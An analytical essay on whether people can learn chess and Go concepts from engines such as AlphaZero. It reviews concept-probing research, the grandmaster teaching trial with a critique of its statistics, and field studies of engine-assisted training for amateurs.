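Go professionals also followed authority long before they had engines. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised White's eighth move in a particular opening. According to Beheim, the move had been gaining popularity and winning a respectable share of games, but it vanished from professional play soon after his criticism. Beheim's earlier research found that players also choose moves partly for their popularity, even after accounting for how well the moves have performed. We would therefore expect a move's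 use to rise or fall steeply if a trusted source had approved or condemned it, whether or not players knew the reason.

Game records could provide a better test if researchers also looked at when players choose not to play a move. For the 3-3 invasion, they could collect positions where it is available but KataGo rates it clearly worse than another move because of stones elsewhere on the board. If professionals had copied the invasion as a habit, they would often play it there too. If they had learned to judge the trade between corner and wall, they would avoid it, though this would still not show that they could explain their choice.

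An amateur who answered the question about move 37 described a corner sequence that is common at that level and has changed because of AlphaGo. Players have almost entirely stopped playing the other variations, although these wouldn't lose the game, because they were told that the moves were now bad and average amateurs lack the skill to follow every nuance.

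## Searching AlphaZero's network for concepts that human games lack

Some researchers have studied the activations in AlphaZero's network to avoid the bias that comes with studying engine games by hand. Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving a position and producing its move probabilities and expected result. A pattern in them that matches no human concept might be something new for people to learn.

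### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

The first step was to check whether AlphaZero had the old concepts. Thomas McGrath and colleagues, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. The network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces 16,384 activations. To find out whether a layer contains a concept, the researchers used a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the activations:

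estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the activations. The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b to fit up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty on large weights that pushes most weights to zero. They left the network unchanged and tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If such a simple formula can predict how freely White's pieces can move, the network must already have done most of the calculation.

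Training a probe requires the right answer for every position, so the researchers used concepts that a program can compute. They took some from Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety, and wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

Probes could detect many of these concepts in the trained network, although AlphaZero's training included no human games. The probes did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so the information came from what AlphaZero had learned.

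The network learned chess concepts in an order that a chess teacher would recognise. The researchers saved copies of it during a million training steps and estimated how much six broad Stockfish concepts contributed to each copy's evaluation. Material, the total worth of a side's pieces, and space began to contribute after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to contribute only after 8,000 steps and mattered little before about 32,000. The values of the individual pieces settled close to the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

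Kramnik gave a similar account before he had seen these results. He studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training, and thought that the copy from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely. It lost all 100 of its games against the copy from step 32,000. He thought the main advance by step 64,000 was in king safety, and that the copy from step 128,000 was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

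Much of the network remained unexplained. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving at about layer 10, so the second half of the network was either choosing a move or computing something not on the researchers' list. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to read from the later layers. The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without naming any concepts in advance, but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

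A successful probe also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept, since the information may be in the network without affecting its moves. And probing can't find new concepts, because someone has to define a concept before training a probe for it.

### From a preferred line to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues replace the human definition with a comparison from AlphaZero's search. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and includes nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, called a concept vector, in the network's activation space. They look for the concepts behind plans, so they need sequences of moves as well as single positions.

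From a starting position, the tree search produces a line that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower or explores less. Suppose the preferred plan works by making White's pieces more active. Positions along that line should then have more activity than positions along a worse one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the worse line. The method looks for the vector v with the

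smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line

The score v · z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. To try to keep irrelevant information out, the researchers make the sum of the entries' absolute values small, which sets most entries to zero. When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

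A vector of zeros satisfies all the inequalities as printed, but it is useless because it gives every position a score of 0. The problem needs another constraint to exclude it, such as requiring the preferred line to score at least 1 higher. The invented example below uses that constraint for a layer with three neurons and a line of two moves.

| Moves played | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
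|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | (−1, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 2, −1) |

The vector (1, 1, 0) works, with margins of 1 and 3, but its entries add up to 2. The vector (0, 0.5, 0) has a margin of exactly 1 after each move, and its entries add up to only 0.5. No smaller sum is possible, because no neuron differs by more than 2 between the lines. The method therefore selects the second neuron, the only one that is clearly more active on the preferred line after both moves.

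A concept vector from the network's main stack of layers has 16,384 entries. The preferred line is only 5 or 10 moves deep, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a longer early version of the paper. For the deeper lines, the researchers add worse lines that branch off after one or more good moves, but each starting position still gives at most a few dozen inequalities. With so few conditions on so many entries, some vector will almost always fit, whether or not there is an idea behind the plan.

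A concept has to apply to more than one position, so the researchers looked for other positions where the same vector scores the preferred line at least as high as a worse one at every step. They called these positions prototypes and later used them as puzzles. But a meaningless vector would have prototypes too. If each comparison were a coin toss, a random vector would pass all five comparisons in a five-move line in about one of every 32 positions. The real rate is probably higher, because successive positions are similar. The method produces many candidate concepts, so its value depends on how the researchers choose among them.

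### Positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree

The researchers selected their starting positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two networks, without search, preferred different moves. In the 2023 version of the paper, the weaker network comes from step 512,000 of training, and 1,308 games yield 3,974 such positions.

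If the stronger network is right in one of these positions, it probably learned the reason late in training, and what AlphaZero learns late is likely to be complicated. But people may have already known it for a century.

The networks may also differ on moves that are equally good. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives an example from the Spanish opening, where many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Of four networks from separate training runs, two assigned about 90 per cent of the probability to one reply, and the other two assigned nearly as much to the other. Two stages of the same run should differ less than separate runs do, and ignoring lines with similar ratings should remove most of the differences over equally good moves.

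### Teaching a weaker version of AlphaZero

The first filter is teachability: whether another player can learn the concept from its prototypes and use it in positions it hasn't seen. Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student because it could already play chess but rarely chose the final version's moves in these positions. For each concept, they picked the latest version whose top-ranked move matched the final version's in less than 20% of the test positions.

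They then trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and measured the overlap again on the rest. Since any lesson from a much stronger player might help, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. In the examples they show, the student was the version of AlphaZero from training step 16,000, and fifty passes through a small set of prototypes helped it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 more steps of self-play would have.

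These results show that a concept's prototypes share something that a network can learn and use elsewhere. But Kramnik found that AlphaZero had only a crude grasp of material at step 16,000, so the student may have been learning fairly ordinary chess. Even on random positions, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good general training material, and some of the improvement may have little to do with any particular concept.

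This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The paper says this resulted from choosing the latest version with an overlap below 0.2 as the student. Perhaps most concepts had no suitable student, because every version that played reasonable chess already agreed with the final one too often. The paper doesn't make clear whether this happened or whether students tried to learn the concepts and failed, so the figure doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts is unteachable.

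### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. For each set they computed the main directions in which the activations vary, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set:

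novelty = squared error with human directions − squared error with AlphaZero's directions

The novelty of the example vector (0, 0.5, 0) can be calculated with k equal to 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0, 0), the multiple closest to the vector is (0, 0, 0), and the squared error is 0.25. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the closest multiple is (0.24, 0.32, 0), and the squared error is 0.09. The novelty is the difference, 0.16. The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

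The researchers also compared the two sets of games as a whole, using rank, the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of neurons in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
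|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The researchers looked for new concepts in layer 19, the last layer of the main stack, and layer 23, which belongs to the part that proposes moves. They chose these layers because AlphaZero's games have a higher rank there than human games, by about 5 per cent in layer 19 and 3 per cent in layer 23. At the input, AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than human games, so the researchers conclude that more varied positions do not explain the difference.

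In layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions and the sampled human games span 7,857, so AlphaZero's games must produce at least 412 independent directions that the human games do not. Schut and colleagues treat the number of independent directions, called the rank, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and they take AlphaZero's higher rank as evidence that it has knowledge people lack.

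### Does AlphaZero know something people don't?

An extra direction in layer 19 is weak evidence of a concept, because a single unusual position can add 1 to the rank. The whole difference in rank at that layer could come from 412 odd positions, or 2.4 per cent of the sample. AlphaZero's games are longer than human games, and some of their late positions may be odd without being instructive. Checking the rank at the input does little to rule this out, because unfamiliar combinations of pieces on familiar squares barely affect it. Comparing two samples of human games from different decades would show how much rank varies when no machine is involved.

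Both sets of games also pass through AlphaZero's network. Because it learned from its own games, it is more likely to represent distinctions that matter in those games than distinctions that matter only in human games. If grandmasters recognise something that AlphaZero does not represent, it won't show up in the network's activations on human games. Game records also contain only the moves people played, so they can miss a plan that a grandmaster knows but rejects as too risky, or never gets to play because opponents avoid the position.

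The novelty filter has a similar bias. The concept vectors come from searches that began in positions from AlphaZero's games, so they would probably fit the directions of those games better than those of human games, even when the idea is familiar. The researchers could check this by deriving vectors for well-known concepts from AlphaZero's games in the same way. If many of them passed the filter, passing it would be weak evidence that a concept is new.

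The method also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any concept that does not. They also acknowledge that a plan may involve several concepts at once. A vector with few non-zero entries may still represent more than one idea. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) assumes that networks represent many features with the same neurons, and uses additional trained networks to separate those features.

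The surviving concepts were selected because a network could learn from their prototypes, so they can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. Some strong moves may have no general reason behind them. In chess endings that computers have solved completely, the only reason for a move sometimes seems to be that all the others fail.

In one example of a concept that survived, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

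Chess players have long known that they can switch an attack from one side to the other, but they may not know that it is the right plan in this position, although it relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to prepare. The researchers say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in which ideas they apply in which positions. This is a more modest kind of knowledge than a wholly new idea, but it is easier to believe, and it agrees with what Sadler and Regan found by studying AlphaZero's games by hand.

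To describe the concepts better, the researchers drew a graph linking them to concepts that people have named. It linked one concept to space and to recapturing pieces. These links show which familiar ideas tend to accompany a concept, but not how it differs from them.

### Do concept vectors survive a shuffled board?

A vector that seems to represent an idea may instead represent a familiar arrangement of pieces. Chess960 can help tell the two apart. It keeps the rules of chess but shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, so memorised openings are useless while ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

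Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to examine a different program, a transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without any search. They took examples of six human concepts from a standard collection of test positions. For Chess960, players rated above 2,200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. They then adapted Schut and colleagues' method to find a sparse vector that scores positions with the concept higher than those without it. The table shows how often the vectors from ordinary chess were right on each kind of position, where guessing would be right half the time.

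| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the pawns on the king's side | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the pawns on the queen's side | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a drop of 10 to 20 per cent. Its detailed results, which also cover two other kinds of probe, show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the program relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding. But the vectors still do far better than guessing, so much of what they capture does not depend on the usual starting position.

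With 40 positions per concept, any single drop could easily be off by several points, although accuracy fell for every concept and every kind of probe. The program also plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so its activations may represent the concepts less well there simply because it evaluates the positions poorly.

Accuracy also fell from 70–85 per cent in the early layers to 50–65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues call the later representations alien. Probes for threats and material also became less accurate in AlphaZero's later layers. But the last layers have to turn a description of the position into a choice of move, and information may disappear once the network has used it, so a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that superhuman concepts have replaced human ones.

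Schut and colleagues worked only with ordinary chess. Testing their vectors in games where the pieces start on unusual squares would be more informative than another rank comparison, because it could show whether a concept such as regrouping across the board still identifies sensible plans.

### Naming a concept and testing whether someone has it

The method interested AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, because it needs no human labels. Similar methods for language models compare pairs of inputs to find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. If these methods keep working as models improve, they might reveal what a model has learned about questions that people can't answer. Researchers can check the results in chess by playing the moves out, but they often have no comparable test in other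 fields.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) cites the AlphaZero study to support its proposal to invent new words for machine concepts, which it calls alien but learnable. The evidence that they are learnable is that the four grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The evidence that they are alien is weaker and comes largely from the rank and novelty comparisons. A new word would also solve only part of the problem, because two players could both use a name for AlphaZero's regrouping concept and still disagree about which positions it covers.

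*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a way to test whether a person has learned a superhuman chess concept. A tester shows them a new position and asks them to predict the machine's value for it. For AlphaZero, the concept vector would supply the correct value. This comes closer to testing an explanation than a puzzle does, because a player can find a puzzle's right move for a different reason. If nobody can query the concept directly, the paper recommends measuring results, such as whether the player's Elo rating rises.

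Another approach is to start with concepts described in words and test whether they explain an engine's preferences. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), a language model proposes motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks, such as a restricted enemy piece. It writes each motif as a short program, so a computer can check any position for it. A motif that explains why Stockfish prefers a move should appear in positions that follow from that move but not in positions that follow from a weaker alternative.

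Many false explanations pass that test. In one position, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two groups perfectly but did little to explain why White stood better. Press and Golubev therefore added positions where play starts with Stockfish's move but a later mistake loses the advantage. These look much like the good positions, and the pawn motif was true of them too. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups, measured on unseen positions.

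When the researchers asked eight language models for motifs directly, the average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17 out of 1. With the researchers' method, in which each model first builds a collection of motifs that occur more often in winning positions, the scores rose to between 0.17 and 0.30. Even these scores are low, since answering by coin toss would average about 0.35. Many real motifs score below that because their answer is the same for nearly all similar positions, so they fail completely in one of the groups.

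Fifteen titled players preferred the new method's explanations in 60 per cent of comparisons, though the margin of error includes 50 per cent. The method also found useful motifs in Go without further tuning. Press and Golubev claim only that the better motifs distinguish good positions from bad ones, not that they reproduce an engine's internal reasoning.

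## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught 13 of the concepts that passed their filters to four of the world's best chess players, then tested the players on new positions. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this work pioneering and says hardly any studies have used the knowledge in chess engines to teach people.

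### How the trial worked

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four had held a world title by the time the final paper came out in 2025. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's games well from the earlier study of its chess knowledge. The results table identifies the players only by number, so readers can't tell whose score is whose.

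Three players worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four, and no two players shared a concept. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept and wrote down their thinking. In the second, they went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move, its main continuation and a few variations. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after.

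The players worked at home, with two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. That left about ten minutes per new puzzle for the players with 12 and less for the player with 16. Each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. The paper's figure of 36 to 48 puzzles counts the first set twice.

The players saw no names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to work out from the examples what AlphaZero was doing. Chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on one theme. Because the players learned from examples alone, the researchers did not have to generate explanations that might be wrong. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the 2023 version of the paper, a correct move chosen for the wrong reason counted as a mistake.

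### What the scores show

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16. The 2023 version also gives this player's scores as 38 per cent before and 44 per cent after, so the 15 may be a misprint for 16. One puzzle hardly affects the total. Together the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the teaching and 47 per cent after it.

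Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The players solved 11 more puzzles in total, an average gain of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report this average with a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant.

That standard error is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If every concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, the changes varied least when the two concepts that got worse lost one puzzle each. The eight that improved must then have gained 13 puzzles between them, and the most even division is five gains of two and three gains of one. The squares of all the changes add up to 25, so

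standard error = √[(25 − 11²/13) / (13 × 12)] ≈ 0.32

Any other set of changes that fits the reported results gives a figure at least as large. Unless the researchers calculated their standard error of 0.12 in some other way, the result is much less certain than they reported.

With a standard error of 0.32, an ordinary t-test still gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce an average change at least this large about one time in 50. But 0.32 is the most favourable case, and larger swings on a few concepts could push the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold. A sign test is unaffected by the size of the changes. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

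Player 1, who solved no puzzles in the first phase, accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other three grandmasters went from solving 13 of 40 puzzles to solving 19 of 39. Even if every answer were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

The players as a group probably did better on the second set, since all four improved and their combined score rose by more than a fifth of the puzzles. But the size of the gain is very uncertain, and the scores can't show which concepts the players learned. The paper suggests that one concept is learnable because a player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. If this player could have solved exactly two of those eight puzzles without any teaching, the random division would put both of them in the second set 21 per cent of the time.

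### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One puzzle for that concept comes from the opening. The player, who had White, moved a bishop to e3 on the ninth move (9.Be3), a natural choice because it brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal.

In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it in the first place. The position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6. AlphaZero has effectively given Black a free move in order to weaken the squares around Black's king.

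Black then castles, which puts the king behind the pawn. The players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight jumps to g4, opening a line for a bishop to attack the queen. AlphaZero takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. Most players would instead look for a way to save the queen.

A queen is usually counted as 9 points, and a knight and a bishop as 3 each. Including the pawn that the queen captured, White has 7 points in return for 9. White nevertheless stands better, because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

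*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a Lichess article by an independent chess writer, compares the two versions and reaches the same conclusion. It also gives a less spectacular reason for 9.Bg5. After 9.Be3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to the edge of the board and push the pawn that was behind it, reaching a good position. That push is less effective if Black already has a pawn on h6, so AlphaZero's move may be useful even if Black never allows the queen sacrifice.

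This explains the move well, and a reader can test it by putting the pawn back on h7. But it explains only one move in one position, and the concept is supposed to cover others too. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice next to White's king, which gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The player missed this move too, but after seeing AlphaZero's lines explained clearly that it stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn, and puts the queen on a better square for the later pawn advance.

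The link between the two puzzles is much less clear than the reasons for the individual moves. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or preventive purposes, often by improving the position of one's own pieces. They acknowledge that the link between the examples may not be obvious. In the discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader could not identify a common theme, and another suggested that the theme was giving up material to create space around the enemy king. The article's author replied that the concept was a kind of mixture of simpler human ones.

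The author also doubts that the grandmasters lacked the concept. Strong players often know an idea and see that it might apply, but choose another move because they miss something several moves later. Grandmasters certainly know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. In the 9.Bg5 line, a player who stops calculating when the knight attacks the queen will think White must retreat and see little reason to provoke the pawn. AlphaZero may have found the move because it calculated further, not because it had an idea people lack.

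That objection is convincing for this puzzle, but deeper calculation does not explain why the players' scores rose, because they can't have become much better at calculating in an hour. They may have learned which lines deserve more calculation, for instance that a line can be worth pursuing even if it loses the queen. That lesson would be useful, but much broader than any single concept.

### A concept that one player did not learn

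The 2023 version of the paper also describes a concept that a player failed to learn. The player found AlphaZero's kingside pawn advance, 33.g4, in one of the concept's puzzles but rejected its queenside pawn advance, 18.a4, in another.

A player can therefore think of the right move and still get the puzzle wrong. The researchers mention overthinking as a possible reason, because players sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then decided against it. Such an answer gets the same score as one from a player who never thought of the move. If the concept is an idea for a plan, a player who names the plan has at least part of the concept but lacks the judgement that the plan works in this position. Go players have the same difficulty with AlphaGo's move 37.

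A few examples may not be enough to teach that judgement. The lines the players studied showed where AlphaZero's plan worked, but a player also needs to know where a similar plan would fail. Schut and colleagues suggest that a future study let players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so they can find out why it didn't choose those moves. The researchers also think players might learn more with unlimited time.

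### What else could have raised the scores

When the researchers taught concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy trained on random positions. The grandmaster study had no similar control group of players who either studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions or took both tests with no teaching in between. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since each concept had only four puzzles before the teaching and four after.

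Schut and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle difficulty may have affected the scores, and that the teaching may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway, so priming should affect them less than it would weaker players.

Research on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one, gives this reply some support. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave chess players problems with both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Stronger players were less likely to get stuck on the familiar solution, but some experts still did. Its presence reduced experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker.

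They also describe a 1990 experiment by Saariluoma that shows how much a few practice problems can affect which solutions players find. Twelve players solved four problems with the same well-known checkmate, then received a problem that allowed this checkmate but also had two shorter solutions. Ten missed both. Half the players then practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When the problem came up again, each group found the solution it had practised and missed the other.

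The handful of practice problems probably reminded Saariluoma's players of a chess idea they already knew, rather than teaching them a new one. AlphaZero's examples could have done the same for the grandmasters, who would then have improved on that concept without learning anything new to chess. But the experiment did not test whether practice makes players look for odd moves in general.

After the second phase, the grandmasters also had a simpler reason to look for less natural moves: they knew that the natural move was often wrong in this set of puzzles. This knowledge would probably help most when the natural move was good but not best, because strong players seldom need a warning to avoid a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave players both kinds of problem. Eight of 17 experts and eight of 17 novices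 chose the familiar move when it was good but not best, but every expert avoided it when it was a blunder.

Their experts, with an average rating of 2,223, were much weaker than the four grandmasters. But stronger players can also use what the first set has revealed about the second. If anything, a world-class player should be better at finding the alternative once they suspect the natural move. The reply about priming doesn't address this, because nobody tells a player in a tournament game that the obvious move is probably wrong.

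The researchers also scored answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's choice. They did not remove puzzles in which another move was almost as good, and some puzzles were weak tests or led only to a draw. In such positions a player can gain a point by guessing AlphaZero's move without playing any better, or get no credit for a move that is practically as strong. Measuring how much each answer lowers the engine's evaluation, as Shin and colleagues did for Go, would have separated these cases from real mistakes.

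Schut and colleagues call the trial a preliminary proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions need a larger study. They tested just four grandmasters because they thought that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn the concepts. They could not tell in advance which concepts were teachable, so they gave each player different ones in order to try more concepts rather than test each on several people.

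### Did the players learn without an explanation?

The grandmasters had not seen the positions in the second set, so they could not score by repeating AlphaZero's moves from memory. If the teaching caused the improvement, it is an example of transfer, even if the players learned only to distrust the natural move. The stronger claim that AlphaZero's concepts entered human chess would require the players to improve more on puzzles for the concepts they had studied than on equally surprising puzzles for other concepts.

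There is less evidence that the players could explain the concepts. They could give reasons for particular moves, such as 21.Qd2, and the scoring rule required some understanding of the move. They were also enthusiastic about AlphaZero's ideas, though one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. But the trial did not ask them to state what the puzzles for a concept had in common, or to predict where the concept would stop applying. The researchers wrote the descriptions in the paper themselves, and their description of the concept behind 9.Bg5 is broad enough to fit many good plans in chess.

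Players may be able to learn such a concept without naming it, since they already recognise many patterns that they would struggle to describe. But names make teaching easier. A reader of the Lichess article made this point with examples such as pins and skewers, two common ways of attacking pieces that stand in a line. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who proposed new words for machine concepts, treat the difficulty as one of communication between people and machines that have different concepts. Kim also worked on the grandmaster trial.

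The trial therefore offers some evidence of transfer, and of players explaining individual moves, but not of anyone being able to explain a concept.

### A trial that could settle it

A better trial could use each player as their own control. Half the players would study concept A and half concept B, and everyone would then solve new puzzles for both. Players would improve more on the concept they had studied if they had learned it, but equally on both if the teaching had only made them look for strange moves. Each puzzle would appear before the teaching for some players and after it for others, so an easier set of puzzles after the teaching could not explain the improvement.

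The test should also include ordinary puzzles in which the natural move is best. Sheridan and Reingold mixed eight such filler problems with their four experimental ones to hide the purpose of the experiment. In a trial with grandmasters, fillers would also show whether players had become too fond of odd moves. Having the chosen moves rated, as Sheridan and Reingold did with five strong players and two chess programs, would give partial credit for a good alternative. Whoever judges the written reasons should not know which concept the player had studied.

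Such a trial would need many more players. If players solved 40 per cent of the puzzles for concepts they hadn't studied and 50 per cent for those they had, researchers would need about 385 answers of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That difference is a little under half the rise that Schut and colleagues found. If each player solved 12 puzzles of each kind, the trial would take about 32 players. This figure is rough because it treats the answers as independent. There aren't 32 players of world-champion strength, so most would have to be ordinary grandmasters.

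To test whether players can explain a concept, the researchers could show them pairs of positions that differ in one detail and ask in which one AlphaZero's plan works. For the queen sacrifice, the detail would be whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7. The players would have too little time to calculate both versions. They would also write down what the puzzles for a concept had in common. Other grandmasters who had not seen those puzzles would then use the description to decide which new positions fit it.

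Researchers outside DeepMind could repeat most of this trial, since the paper's supporting information contains every puzzle the grandmasters received, and anyone can check those positions with Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero. They cannot regrade the original results, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero and the players' individual answers are private.

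## Experiments in turning engine output into lessons for ordinary players

There are millions of amateurs but few grandmasters, so researchers can test different ways of teaching amateurs on large groups. An engine can show the best move, score the player's move or show a line of play. Other programs can choose puzzles based on a player's record or explain a move in words.

### Help on demand and help at set moments

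Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week field experiment with 216 chess club members. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the members had all trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 plus bonuses of up to $150 and played training games against an engine set to their level.

The project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes two versions of the training. In both, the program told students when a position contained an important opportunity, but not what it was. After a student moved, the program either confirmed that the move was best or showed the best move and explained it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they moved, with the idea behind it and a likely continuation.

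Students without the button improved by 64 per cent and students with it by 30 per cent, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The button had helped them play better during training, but they did worse when tested without help. The difference was still there weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*

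The students who learned less had access to more explanations, so a lack of explanations can't have held them back. Asking for help did harm when a position was hard but within a student's reach, and made little difference when it was very easy or very hard. Requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, although students knew the risk. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on."

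Students with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing fewer games would by itself have reduced a gain of 64 per cent to about 49 per cent, so missed practice would explain a little less than half of the difference. Students who had spent more time on chess before the study lost less by having the button, but stronger players did not lose less than beginners.

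The experiment shows that it matters whether players try to find a move before they see it. It can't show whether the explanations helped, because both groups received them, and it doesn't show that the button was worse than no engine at all. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than students outside the study, though students who signed up may already have been keener. Forty per cent of the students with the button said they would prefer no tips in future training.

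### Who asks an engine for feedback

Most amateurs decide for themselves when to consult an engine. *Who Benefits from AI?*, by Christoph Riedl and Eric Bogert, follows each of 52,251 players on the chess site Lichess for up to 50 games against computer programs. After a game, a player could have Stockfish grade every move and show the best alternatives.

Players asked for this feedback after 21 per cent of their wins but 11 per cent of their losses. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. Each loss a player had analysed was associated with a rise of 0.05 points in the accuracy of later play, and each analysed win with a fall of the same size, on a scale where the average game scored 88 out of 100. In an earlier version of the study, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert took this to mean that feedback on failures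 improves play and feedback on successes harms it.

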